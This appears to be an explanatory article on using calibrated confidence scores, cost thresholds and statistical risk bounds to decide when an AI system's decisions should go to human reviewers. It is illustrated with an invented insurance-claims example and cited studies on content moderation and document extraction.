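# Calibrated confidence and conformal prediction as triggers for escalating AI decisions to humans

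## What it means to escalate a decision, and the terms used

Escalation means handing a decision to a person instead of letting an AI system's answer stand. An insurer, for example, might let a model approve or refuse most claims and send the doubtful ones to a claims handler. The hope is that the model quickly handles the cases it gets right, and people spend their time on the cases it would get wrong. The idea comes from character recognition, and *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) is one of the earliest treatments of a machine that may decline to answer.

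Older papers use the terms rejection, abstention or deferral. These are broader than escalation, which means sending a case to a person, because a model that rejects a case has only declined to answer it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rejected loan application, which may go to a banker or to a more complex model, perhaps one with data that cost more to obtain.

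Usually, a model answers a case and attaches a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The AI's answer stands if the score reaches a threshold; otherwise, a person decides. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses f(x) for the answer to case x, κ(x) for the score and θ for the threshold. A selection function g(x) equals 1 when κ(x) ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, and the AI decides the cases where g(x) = 1.

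Scores can be obtained in several ways. Many neural classifiers end in a "softmax" layer, which gives each possible answer a positive number, with the numbers adding up to one. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the largest of these numbers as the score. Other researchers train several models and measure how much they disagree. Many commercial language models do not expose their internal probabilities, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, prompted three of them to write out a probability for every option in a multiple-choice question. A score between 0 and 1 can be read as the probability of being right only if it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right.

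Because the rule works on the model's output, an engineer can add it to an existing model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this design a dependent rejector. The survey also covers filters that screen cases before the model receives them, and models trained with "no answer" as a possible output.

### An invented example: 10,000 insurance claims

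In this invented example, an insurer's AI has processed 10,000 claims and given each one of four confidence scores. Experts have since established the right decision on every claim. The last two columns show the results if the AI decides the claims in that row and all rows above it, and people decide the rest.

| Confidence score | Claims | AI errors | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
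| 0.98 | 5,000 | 100 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.90 | 3,000 | 300 | 80% | 5.0% |
| 0.75 | 1,200 | 300 | 92% | 7.6% |
| 0.60 | 800 | 320 | 100% | 10.2% |

The acceptance rate is the share of cases the AI decides itself, and the escalation rate is one minus that. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases the AI decides. With the threshold at 0.90, the AI decides 8,000 claims and gets 400 wrong, so the selective risk is 5%. The base error rate, written μ, is the error rate the AI would have if it decided every case. Here it would make 1,020 errors in 10,000 claims, so μ is 10.2%. The scores in this example are calibrated, since the AI is wrong on 2% of the claims it scored 0.98, on 10% of those it scored 0.90, and so on for lower scores.

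In symbols the acceptance rate is E[g(X)], the average of the selection function over all cases, and the selective risk is

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)],

where Y is the true answer and ℓ is a loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An insurer that thinks a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment could choose a loss that weighs the two differently, and selective risk would then be an average loss instead of an error rate.

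Going down the table, the insurer automates more decisions and makes more errors, and a growing share of the added decisions are wrong. Moving the threshold from 0.98 to 0.90 adds 3,000 automatic decisions, of which 300, or one in ten, are wrong. The error rate rises to one in four for the next 1,200 decisions (300 errors) and two in five for the last 800. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) named this relationship the risk-coverage trade-off, and a plot of selective risk against the acceptance rate is called a risk-coverage curve.

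The curve runs from the base error rate, where the AI decides every case, to zero error. El-Yaniv and Wiener found that a learner can guarantee zero error and still decide some cases if it chooses among finitely many candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. With infinitely many candidates, this guarantee does not hold in general. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution of cases on which any learner that ensures zero error must reject every case. The insurer is in a similar position. Its top band contains 100 errors, so a threshold can bring the AI's errors to zero only by escalating all 10,000 claims.

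The curve depends on the score as well as on the model. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One was the softmax score, and the other measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. When each score was used to select 60% of the images for the classifier to decide, the error rate on those images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the other.

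Selective risk doesn't cover the cases that go to people, and a good rule has to choose those well too. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) says that a rule should escalate the cases the system would otherwise get wrong and waste little human effort on cases it had right. With the threshold at 0.90, people receive 2,000 claims, of which the AI was wrong on 620 and right on 1,380. If the insurer lets the AI decide only the top band, people receive 920 of the 1,020 errors, but also 4,080 claims the AI had right.

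The insurer still has to choose a point on the curve. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes three ways to do this: assign penalties to errors and rejections, fix the acceptance rate and minimise the risk, or fix the risk and maximise the acceptance rate. An insurer with staff to review 2,000 claims has in effect fixed its acceptance rate at 80%. One that will tolerate 4% errors can't simply pick a threshold to match, because the table has no error rate between 2% and 5%. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition lets g(x) be a probability, so in theory the insurer could accept the top band and a random five-ninths of the next, giving a selective risk of 4% at an acceptance rate of about 67%. But few insurers would want to explain to a customer that chance decided whether a person read the claim, so a score with finer gradations is the better remedy.

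### Calibration data, exchangeability and distribution shift

The insurer could fill in the table only because it knew the right decision on every claim, which it does not know for new claims. It therefore sets the threshold using calibration data, which are labelled cases held back from training. A model usually does better on the cases it was trained on, so a threshold set on those would let too many errors through.

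Applying a result from the calibration data to a new case requires assuming that the new case is of the same kind, and the usual form of this assumption is exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, explain informally that a sequence is exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. Formally, every reordering of the sequence has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are claims drawn without replacement from a fixed pile, even though each draw changes what is left. Exchangeability rules out any difference between the new claim and the old ones that arises because the new one came later.

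Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model handles in use and those in the calibration data. If the insurer calibrates in a dry year and a river then floods, or if it starts selling motorcycle policies, the table may no longer describe the claims it receives. Confidence will not necessarily drop on such cases. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a model cannot recover the right answer from the features it has, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. Most standard classifiers learn how features relate to answers but not how common those features are, so they cannot detect novelty, and an AI that was never trained on motorcycle claims may well give one a score of 0.98.

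### Two words with two meanings

"Coverage" means the acceptance rate in the literature on selective classification, but in the literature on conformal prediction it means the probability that a prediction set (a set of candidate answers returned in place of a single answer) contains the true one. "Set coverage" is a safer name for that probability. The two quantities can differ widely. For example, if a system returns both "approve" and "refuse" on half its claims and a single answer on the other half, and one in ten of those single answers is wrong, its set coverage is 95%, because a set with both answers always contains the true one. Its acceptance rate is only 50%, and its selective risk is 10%. Raising set coverage also tends to lower the acceptance rate, because it makes the sets larger and leaves fewer cases with a single answer. A paper's method does not always show which meaning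 it uses. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* sorts its cases with a conformal procedure but uses "coverage" to mean the share automated.

"Calibration" may mean the match between confidence and frequency, or it may mean fitting a threshold on held-out labelled data. The second does not require the first. Wang and colleagues fit a threshold this way and stress that their guarantee does not assume the underlying models are calibrated in the first sense. Pugnana and colleagues use "coverage-calibration" to mean choosing the threshold on held-out data so that the AI decides a target share of cases.

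### Four answers to the question of when to escalate

The oldest rule, from Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, is to escalate when calibrated confidence falls below a threshold derived from the losses assigned to an error and to a review. Geifman and El-Yaniv have the user choose a target risk α and a small failure probability δ, then use labelled data to compute a threshold whose selective risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. Wang and colleagues and *Careful Judge* (2026) both construct a prediction set by a conformal method and escalate when it contains more than one answer. Researchers on "learning to defer", including David Madras, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, fit the rule using data on both human and AI decisions, and escalate when the person is likely to do better.

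These approaches overlap a good deal in practice. Chow's rule and Geifman and El-Yaniv's both compare a score with a threshold, but they differ in what the user must supply. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone can put a meaningful number on the harm of an autopilot disengaging needlessly, and think an acceptable error rate is easier to specify. In *Careful Judge*, the prediction set contains only the AI's answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and every possible answer otherwise, so escalating by set size and escalating by confidence select the same cases. The guarantees still differ, because a bound on selective risk applies to errors among the cases the AI decides itself, while set coverage applies to all cases, including escalated ones.

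The approaches differ on four questions, and the insurance example shows why each matters. One is whether the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. In the table it does, because most of the errors are in the low-confidence bands. But an AI that gave every claim a confidence of 0.898 would be perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 89.8% of them, and its confidence would give no reason to escalate one claim before another. Any approach that starts from the AI's confidence can have this weakness, even if it has a proven bound.

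An average guarantee may not protect a particular case. With the threshold at 0.90, the insurer can truthfully report a selective risk of 5%, yet the 3,000 claimants in the second band face an error rate of 10%. This problem most affects proven bounds and conformal sets, because their guarantees hold on average.

It is also uncertain whether a guarantee still holds when the data change, or when an AI agent acts in many steps and each step depends on earlier results. Wang and colleagues had their models debate over several rounds. Their guarantee holds for any round fixed in advance, but they do not claim it for a system that stops as soon as a round leaves only one answer.

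Finally, escalation reduces errors only if people correct the cases they are sent. Of the four approaches, only learning to defer includes the person's accuracy in its rule. With the threshold at 0.90, if reviewers correct all 620 wrong answers among their 2,000 claims and introduce no new ones, the insurer's total falls from 1,020 errors to 400. If they approve whatever the AI proposed, the total stays at 1,020. The selective risk is 5% in both cases.

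## Escalating when calibrated confidence falls below a cost threshold

If a confidence score is a true probability, the decision to escalate depends only on that probability, the cost of an error and the cost of a review. Chow's rule is to escalate a case when the expected cost of an error, which is the probability that the answer is wrong multiplied by the cost of a wrong answer, is higher than the cost of a review. The review costs money whether or not the answer is wrong.

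### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the AI's answer to a claim is right, c_e the cost of an error and c_r the cost of a review. Suppose for now that the reviewer never errs. If the answer stands, the expected cost is (1 − p) · c_e. If it goes to a person, the cost is c_r. Escalation is cheaper when

(1 − p) · c_e > c_r, or equivalently p < 1 − c_r / c_e.

The total cost is the sum of the costs of the individual claims, and a decision on one claim does not change the cost of another, so choosing the lower-cost option for each claim minimizes the total. Hellman and Raviv (1970) pointed out in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the reviewer sometimes errs, escalation is worth less and the threshold is lower.

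In the insurance example, suppose an error costs 100 and a review costs 15. The threshold is 1 − 15/100 = 0.85, so the AI should decide the claims it scored 0.98 or 0.90 and people should decide the rest.

| Claims the AI decides | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Scored 0.98 | 10,000 | 75,000 | 85,000 |
| Scored 0.90 or more | 40,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |
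| Scored 0.75 or more | 70,000 | 12,000 | 82,000 |
| All | 102,000 | 0 | 102,000 |

Reviewing the 3,000 claims in the 0.90 band would cost the insurer 45,000 and prevent 30,000 in losses from errors, so the insurer is better off accepting those errors. In the 0.75 band, reviews would cost 18,000 and prevent 30,000 in losses, so they are worthwhile.

When the probabilities are right, the threshold does not depend on the mix of claims, and it can be adjusted to the costs of each claim. If a storm brings in twice as many doubtful claims, the insurer escalates more of them, but the correct threshold is still 0.85. If a mistake on a large commercial policy costs 1,000 and a review still costs 15, the threshold for that policy is 0.985.

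The two kinds of error may also have different costs. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 200 and a wrongful payment costs 50. At 90% confidence, a refusal has an expected error cost of 20, which is more than the 15 a review costs, while an approval has an expected error cost of 5. The insurer should escalate the refusal and let the approval stand. Applying the same limit of 15 on expected error cost to both decisions gives confidence thresholds of 0.925 for refusals and 0.70 for approvals.

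Exact probabilities also allow planning without labelled cases. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the escalation rate changes with the threshold. The insurer can similarly use its scores to predict 400 errors among 5,000 claims at a 2% risk and 3,000 at a 10% risk, which is the number the experts found. Hellman and Raviv derived an upper limit on the workload. With a confidence threshold t, every escalated case has an error probability above 1 − t, so the escalation rate cannot exceed μ / (1 − t), where μ is the base error rate. The insurer's limit is 0.102 / 0.15, or 68%, far above the actual 20%. The limit is more useful for an accurate AI. With a base error rate of 1.5% and the same costs, people would receive at most a tenth of the claims.

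Hellman and Raviv also noted that in a choice between two answers the threshold is at least one half, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least one half. So if both kinds of error cost the same, a review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile.

### Three goals that lead to the same kind of rule

Many organisations can't put both costs on one scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the case where the costs of errors and rejections are in different physical units. An insurer may know what an hour of a claims handler's time costs but have no agreed figure for wrongly refusing a sick person's claim. It could then use one of the other two goals and fix either the selective risk or the acceptance rate.

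Franc and colleagues proved that all three goals lead to the same kind of rule. It uses the conditional risk of a case, which is the expected loss if the AI's answer stands:

r(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · ℓ(f(x), y).

When every error has a loss of 1, the conditional risk is one minus the probability that the answer is right. For each goal, there is an optimal rule that accepts answers with a conditional risk below some threshold and escalates those above it. At exactly the threshold, the rule may have to pick at random. Informally, a threshold works because if a rule accepted a risky case and escalated a safer one, swapping the two would lower the selective risk without changing the acceptance rate, so the original rule could not be optimal.

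When the costs are known, the threshold on conditional risk equals the cost of a review. When the goal is a target risk, the target applies to the average across accepted cases, so low-risk cases leave room for some above the target. An insurer with a 4% target can therefore accept the whole top band, at a 2% risk, and 1,667 claims (five-ninths) from the 0.90 band, which puts its threshold on conditional risk at 10%. If it escalated every claim with a risk above 4%, its selective risk would be 2%, and it would do 1,667 unnecessary reviews.

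With a fixed acceptance rate, the insurer ranks the claims by risk and accepts the safest until it reaches the rate.

Setting a threshold for a target risk or a fixed acceptance rate requires knowledge of the cases rather than known costs. Franc and colleagues' formula for a target risk requires the full distribution of cases and answers, which nobody has, so they suggest tuning the threshold on data instead. Tuning for a target risk requires cases labelled with the right answers. A sample of scores is enough to set the threshold for a fixed acceptance rate, but measuring the resulting risk still requires labelled cases. Both thresholds may need to change if the mix of cases changes.

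These two goals also require less of the score, which only has to put cases in the right order. Franc and colleagues define a "proper uncertainty score" as one that is always higher for a case with a higher conditional risk. Such a score is enough for both goals, and its values need not be probabilities. Calibration matters most for Chow's rule, because an insurer that compares confidence with 1 − c_r / c_e needs the confidence values themselves to be right.

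Choosing a target risk or an acceptance rate still implies a judgment about costs. Franc and Prusa, in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, worked out the explicit relation between a target risk and the cost of a rejection. An insurer that accepts exactly 80% of the claims in the table acts as if a review costs between 10% and 25% as much as an error, since it accepts claims with a 10% risk and reviews those with a 25% risk. If its managers think a wrongful refusal is a hundred times worse than a review, their acceptance rate is too high.

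### Turning scores into probabilities

Suppose the insurer's AI ranks claims in the same order as before but scores them too high. The experts' decisions show how often the AI was right in each score band.

| Raw score | Claims | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.0050 |
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0150 |
| 0.88 | 1,200 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.0156 |
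| 0.70 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.0080 |

With the threshold at 0.85, the AI now decides the 1,200 claims it scored at 0.88, and the total cost rises from 70,000 to 82,000. The threshold is correct for the costs, but the insurer is comparing it with the wrong confidence scores.

A reliability diagram plots confidence on one axis and the observed share of correct answers on the other. Perfect calibration appears as a diagonal line, as the software company Extend explains in its advice on document processing. All four of the insurer's points lie on the overconfident side of that line.

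Expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

For the insurer, the ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.0436. This value depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others within a wide bin. The ECE is also only loosely related to cost. The whole loss of 12,000 comes from the third band, where the error in the score moves the claims across the threshold. The second band contributes almost as much to the ECE but costs the insurer nothing, since both 0.95 and 0.90 are above the threshold of 0.85. An insurer that already knows its costs should therefore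 check calibration most carefully near its threshold.

Overconfidence in neural networks became a prominent research topic in 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older, smaller networks but much worse calibrated. Temperature scaling, a very simple correction, worked well on most of their datasets.

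Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a number T before the softmax layer turns them into probabilities. Engineers choose the T that makes the right answers in the calibration data most probable. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and no value of T changes which answer ranks first. Fitting T to the insurer's claims, which each have two possible answers, gives T ≈ 1.32 and changes the four scores to 0.97, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.66. These still don't match the observed 0.98, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, but the third band is now below 0.85 and the total cost returns to 70,000.

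Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))), where s is the raw score. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises. With the insurer's data, it would reproduce the four observed frequencies exactly. This flexibility means it needs more labelled cases, because a step based on 20 claims mostly reflects chance.

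None of these corrections can make a score separate right answers from wrong ones if it doesn't already. When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order, and isotonic regression can change the order only by creating ties.

Calibration is also a weaker property than Chow's proof requires. He took p to be the probability given everything the model observes about the case, whereas a calibrated score only has to match the average accuracy of all the cases that share it. The 0.90 band could contain 2,000 motor claims with 20 errors and 1,000 flood claims with 280. The score would be calibrated, yet sending the flood claims to people would cost 15,000 and prevent errors worth 28,000. With calibrated confidence, the 0.85 threshold gives the lowest cost of any rule based only on the score, but a rule that uses more information about the case may do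 better.

### Fumera's objection and class-specific thresholds

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, argued that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Their example has two classes that overlap along one measured feature. In the overlap, the model overestimates the probability of the first class and therefore underestimates that of the second. With a single threshold, it accepts some answers of the first class that it should reject and rejects some of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but makes the second worse, so no single threshold works for both classes.

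One method sets a separate threshold for each class the model can predict, higher where the model is overconfident and lower where it is underconfident. The algorithm starts with no rejections and raises one threshold at a time, always choosing the change that raises accuracy the most per additional rejection. It stops at the highest rejection rate the user allows, and it may miss the best combination of thresholds.

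Fumera and colleagues tested the method on optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with 5,124 pixels for training and 5,820 for testing. Two classifiers sorted the pixels into five kinds of land cover, including sugar beet, potatoes and bare soil. At rejection rates of up to 20%, the class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's single threshold.

That result is weaker than it looks because Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Setting all five thresholds to the same value reproduces Chow's rule, so on those pixels the best set of five can never do worse than the best single threshold. The experiment shows that separate thresholds helped on those pixels, but not how much of the gain would carry over to new ones.

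The objection is sound, and it matters most when a model's errors differ between classes. If a model is overconfident to the same degree on every class, recalibration repairs its scores and Chow's rule works again. If it is overconfident about approvals and underconfident about refusals, the scores rank cases in the wrong order, and a single correction applied to all of them can't fix the ranking. The insurer could recalibrate approvals and refusals separately, which has much the same effect as giving them separate thresholds. Both remedies divide the calibration data into smaller groups, and neither helps with errors that vary within a class.

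### A test in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried a cost threshold on language models that judge whether online content breaks a policy. The model answers each question with a single digit that stands for "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" (the material is unclear) or "inconclusive definition" (the policy does not cover the case).

The researchers took three kinds of signal from each answer. The first came from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible digits, and included the largest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The second was the confidence the model stated when asked, and the third was whether it had chosen one of the "inconclusive" digits. The researchers then trained a second, much simpler model on labelled examples to predict whether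 the answer was right, and used Platt scaling or isotonic regression to turn its output into a probability.

The study used 1,680 English texts labeled for categories such as hate and self-harm, and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. Each pairing of a text with a category counted as a separate case. The researchers tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. To make the models comparable, they fixed the number of wrong answers in each test set at 135 of about 900 cases for text and 45 of about 300 for video.

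Bachar and colleagues calculated the cost of a review by multiplying reviewing time by hourly pay. They estimated the cost of an error as the business lost when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. They then tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on validation data and kept the one with the lowest cost, which was consistently close to 0.5.

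On the text data, the combined score had a lower reported cost than any single signal for all seven models tested. Trusting every answer had a reported cost of $127.

| Language model | Best single signal: cost (escalation rate) | Combined score: cost (escalation rate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $132 (37%) | $38 (16%) |
| GPT-4o | $74 (31%) | $51 (17%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $69 (29%) | $45 (24%) |
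| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $122 (35%) | $77 (25%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $74 (28%) | $41 (18%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $97 (33%) | $69 (26%) |
| Qwen3-14B | $98 (9%) | $56 (23%) |

Bachar and colleagues' dollar figures understate the total cost of reviews and missed errors because their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It adds the cost of each missed error and each review, then subtracts the cost of an error for each one caught, even though caught errors are already excluded from the cost of missed errors. For GPT-4o mini, the combined score escalated 148 cases. At the study's cost ratio, those reviews alone come to about $89, more than double the reported total of $38.

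The reported figures imply that about 95 of the 148 were errors and that about 40 errors were missed. Together, the reviews and missed errors cost roughly $127, the same as trusting every answer. For the other six models, this total is between about $130 and $170, so escalation would have lost money. The combined score still beats the best single signal for GPT-4o mini, which costs about $229 calculated this way, but the saving is about 45% instead of the reported 71%.

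Chow's rule explains the poor return. At a cost ratio of 0.64, a review is worth its cost only if the answer has more than a 64% chance of being wrong, so the confidence threshold is 0.36. About 64% of the cases escalated for GPT-4o mini were wrong, so escalating them broke even. On a yes-or-no question, the system can instead reverse an answer that is probably wrong, at no cost. If both kinds of error cost the same and the probabilities are accurate, no review would be worth its cost at this ratio.

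This result reflects the cost estimate more than the signal. An estimate based on lost business omits the harm to people who see violent material or whose posts a platform wrongly removes, and a higher cost of error would make reviews worth their cost. With the insurer's ratio of 0.15, the same 148 escalations would cut GPT-4o mini's total cost to about $59, less than half the cost of trusting every answer. Bachar and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions held for ratios from 0.4 to 0.9, but those conclusions rest on the same formula. They also acknowledge that real costs vary with the content's severity and the reviewer's expertise.

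The evidence that the combined score predicts errors better does not depend on the cost formula. It includes the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. For GPT-4o mini on text, AUROC rose from 84% with the best single signal to 93% with the combined score. Results on video were mixed. AUROC rose from 84% to 89% for GPT-4o mini but fell from 75% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the reported cost hardly changed for the Qwen and Llama models.

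Bachar and colleagues also removed each kind of signal in turn. On text, removing the signals based on the digits' probabilities raised the reported cost the most for most models. Removing the stated confidence raised it by roughly 5% to 15%. The "inconclusive" answers made the clearest difference for the two Gemini Flash-Lite models, where they flagged wrong answers that the model had given a high probability. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made them more confident and less well calibrated, so the researchers left that version out of their results.

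### Field-level confidence in document review

Commercial document processing already uses confidence thresholds, often with a separate one for each piece of information. Microsoft's Azure Content Understanding extracts values such as an invoice total and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action* on Microsoft's developer blog, explains that a separate model trained for the purpose produces the score. The system does not use the language model's own stated confidence, because language models tend to be overconfident and can describe a misread value as fluently as a correct one.

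Microsoft's guidance to customers gives the example of sending an invoice to a person when the confidence score for its total is below 0.80. It suggests a lower threshold for a comments field and a higher one for a contract's end date. This is Chow's rule with costs that vary by field, although the guidance does not require customers to specify those costs. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of 0.80 is right for a company whose reviews cost a fifth as much as an error in the total.

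The scores can improve without being calibrated. Microsoft announced in August 2026 that an update had raised the accuracy of the scores by up to 14% in internal evaluations, as measured by AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the values. After such an update, a score of 0.80 may correspond to a different error rate than before, so a customer who keeps the old threshold could be reviewing too many values or too few.

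Filcik advises customers to calibrate the scores against their own representative documents. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* makes a similar case about a model that sorts financial complaints into seven categories, and calls a cutoff of 0.8 arbitrary unless it is backed by measurements on the task itself. Its test used 300 labelled complaints to examine the scores, another 300 to choose the cutoff and 3,000 more to check it. Baeke (2026), who built an invoice viewer on Microsoft's service, warns in *Azure Content Understanding* against relying on the confidence score alone.

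Filcik reports that a large insurance organisation cut its human review burden by nearly 50% with the service, compared with its previous systems. The figure comes from the vendor and covers only the cost of reviews. Chow's rule also includes errors in the values that people no longer check, and the insurer would need to know how many of these errors there were to tell whether it had saved money.

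## Setting the threshold to bound the error rate on automated decisions

An insurer can control the error rate on the claims its AI decides even if the AI's confidence scores are not true probabilities. It can choose a threshold, have experts check a sample of the claims that score above it, and count the AI's mistakes. The score only determines which claims the experts check, so overconfidence does not distort the count. If the score ranks claims badly, however, the insurer has to escalate more of them to reach the same error rate.

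A sample may, however, contain unusually few errors by chance, which makes a threshold look safer than it is. An insurer that tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that looks safe will tend to pick one for which this happened. Correcting for both effects gives a threshold whose selective risk stays below a target α with a known probability.

### What a labelled sample can prove

Suppose the AI would decide 200 of the insurer's calibration claims at some threshold, and experts find six errors among them. The observed selective risk is 3%, but the true rate could easily be higher. The exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the highest true rate that is still plausible. For w errors in n accepted cases, it is the value b that solves

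Σ_{j=0}^{w} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing w errors or fewer if the true rate is b. With six errors in 200 and δ = 0.05, b is 5.8%, so the insurer can certify a target of 6% with 95% confidence, but not 5%.

When the sample contains no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. At 95% confidence, the number of accepted cases needed is roughly three divided by the target error rate.

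| Target risk | Accepted cases needed with no errors | Accepted cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

This method is a poor fit for rare but serious errors because bounding their rate takes a large sample. If an insurer checks 500 automatically decided claims and finds no errors, it can conclude only that the error rate is below about 0.6%. To show that fewer than one claim in 10,000 is wrongfully refused, it would have to check 29,956 claims and find no wrongful refusals.

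The AI also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% target, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 2,995 claims. The labels have to be very accurate, since an expert who misjudges one claim in 200 can't show that the AI misjudges fewer than one in 1,000. For errors that must be this rare, the insurer would do better to escalate a whole category, such as every refusal of urgent treatment, whatever the confidence score.

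### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv built the binomial bound into an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, m labelled cases, a target risk and δ. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence score.
2. Use the score of the middle case as a trial threshold.
3. Count the errors among the cases at or above that threshold and calculate the binomial bound, with δ/k in place of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
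4. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
5. After k rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

Each round has at most a δ/k chance of producing a bound below the true risk, so the chance that any of the k bounds is too low is at most δ. Halving the range each round keeps k small. For example, 5,000 labelled cases require only 13 rounds.

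The proof holds for any confidence score, but it guarantees only the bound that the algorithm returns, which may be above the target error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the gap can be large if the score ranks cases very badly. A user therefore has to check the returned bound before relying on the threshold.

The best-known result in "Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" used about 25,000 ImageNet images to set the threshold and another 25,000 to test it. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The target error rate was 2%, with at most a 0.1% chance (δ = 0.001) that the true rate would exceed it. The ResNet-50 network decided 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. When only the top guess counted, it decided 26%. The network dates from 2015, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

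### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as testing many hypotheses, one for each candidate threshold. Each hypothesis is that the threshold's selective risk is above α. If a test on the calibration data rejects this hypothesis, the user can certify the threshold. The framework also covers losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a payment wrongly withheld, but for these it replaces the binomial bound with a looser inequality.

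The chance of at least one false rejection grows with the number of hypotheses tested. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that for N independent tests at level δ, this chance is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which is 64% for 20 tests at 5%. Tests of neighbouring thresholds share most of their cases, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

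The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests, so testing many thresholds requires many more cases. With 1,001 thresholds, certifying a 1% target error rate would take 986 accepted cases without an error instead of 299.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem by using the full δ for every test. The insurer lists its thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration data. It calculates the binomial bound at the strictest threshold and, if the bound is no higher than α, moves to the next one. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

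The table applies this to the insurer's four score bands, with a target of 6% and δ = 0.05. One version uses all 10,000 labelled claims, and the other uses 500 claims with the same proportions of errors.

| Threshold | Errors among accepted claims, 10,000 labelled | Bound | Errors among accepted claims, 500 labelled | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 of 5,000 | 2.4% | 5 of 250 | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 400 of 8,000 | 5.4% | 20 of 400 | 7.2% |
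| 0.75 | 700 of 9,200 | 8.1% | not tested | |

With 10,000 labelled claims, the insurer can use the 0.90 threshold and let the AI decide 80% of claims. With 500, it has to use 0.98, and the AI can decide only 50%. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, but the smaller sample makes the estimate of its error rate less certain, so another 30% of claims go to people.

The sequence should start at a threshold that accepts enough calibration cases for the first test to be passable. If the strictest threshold accepts ten cases and all ten are right, the upper bound on the error rate is still 26%, so the first test fails and the insurer certifies no threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this in an ImageNet experiment by leaving out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 calibration cases.

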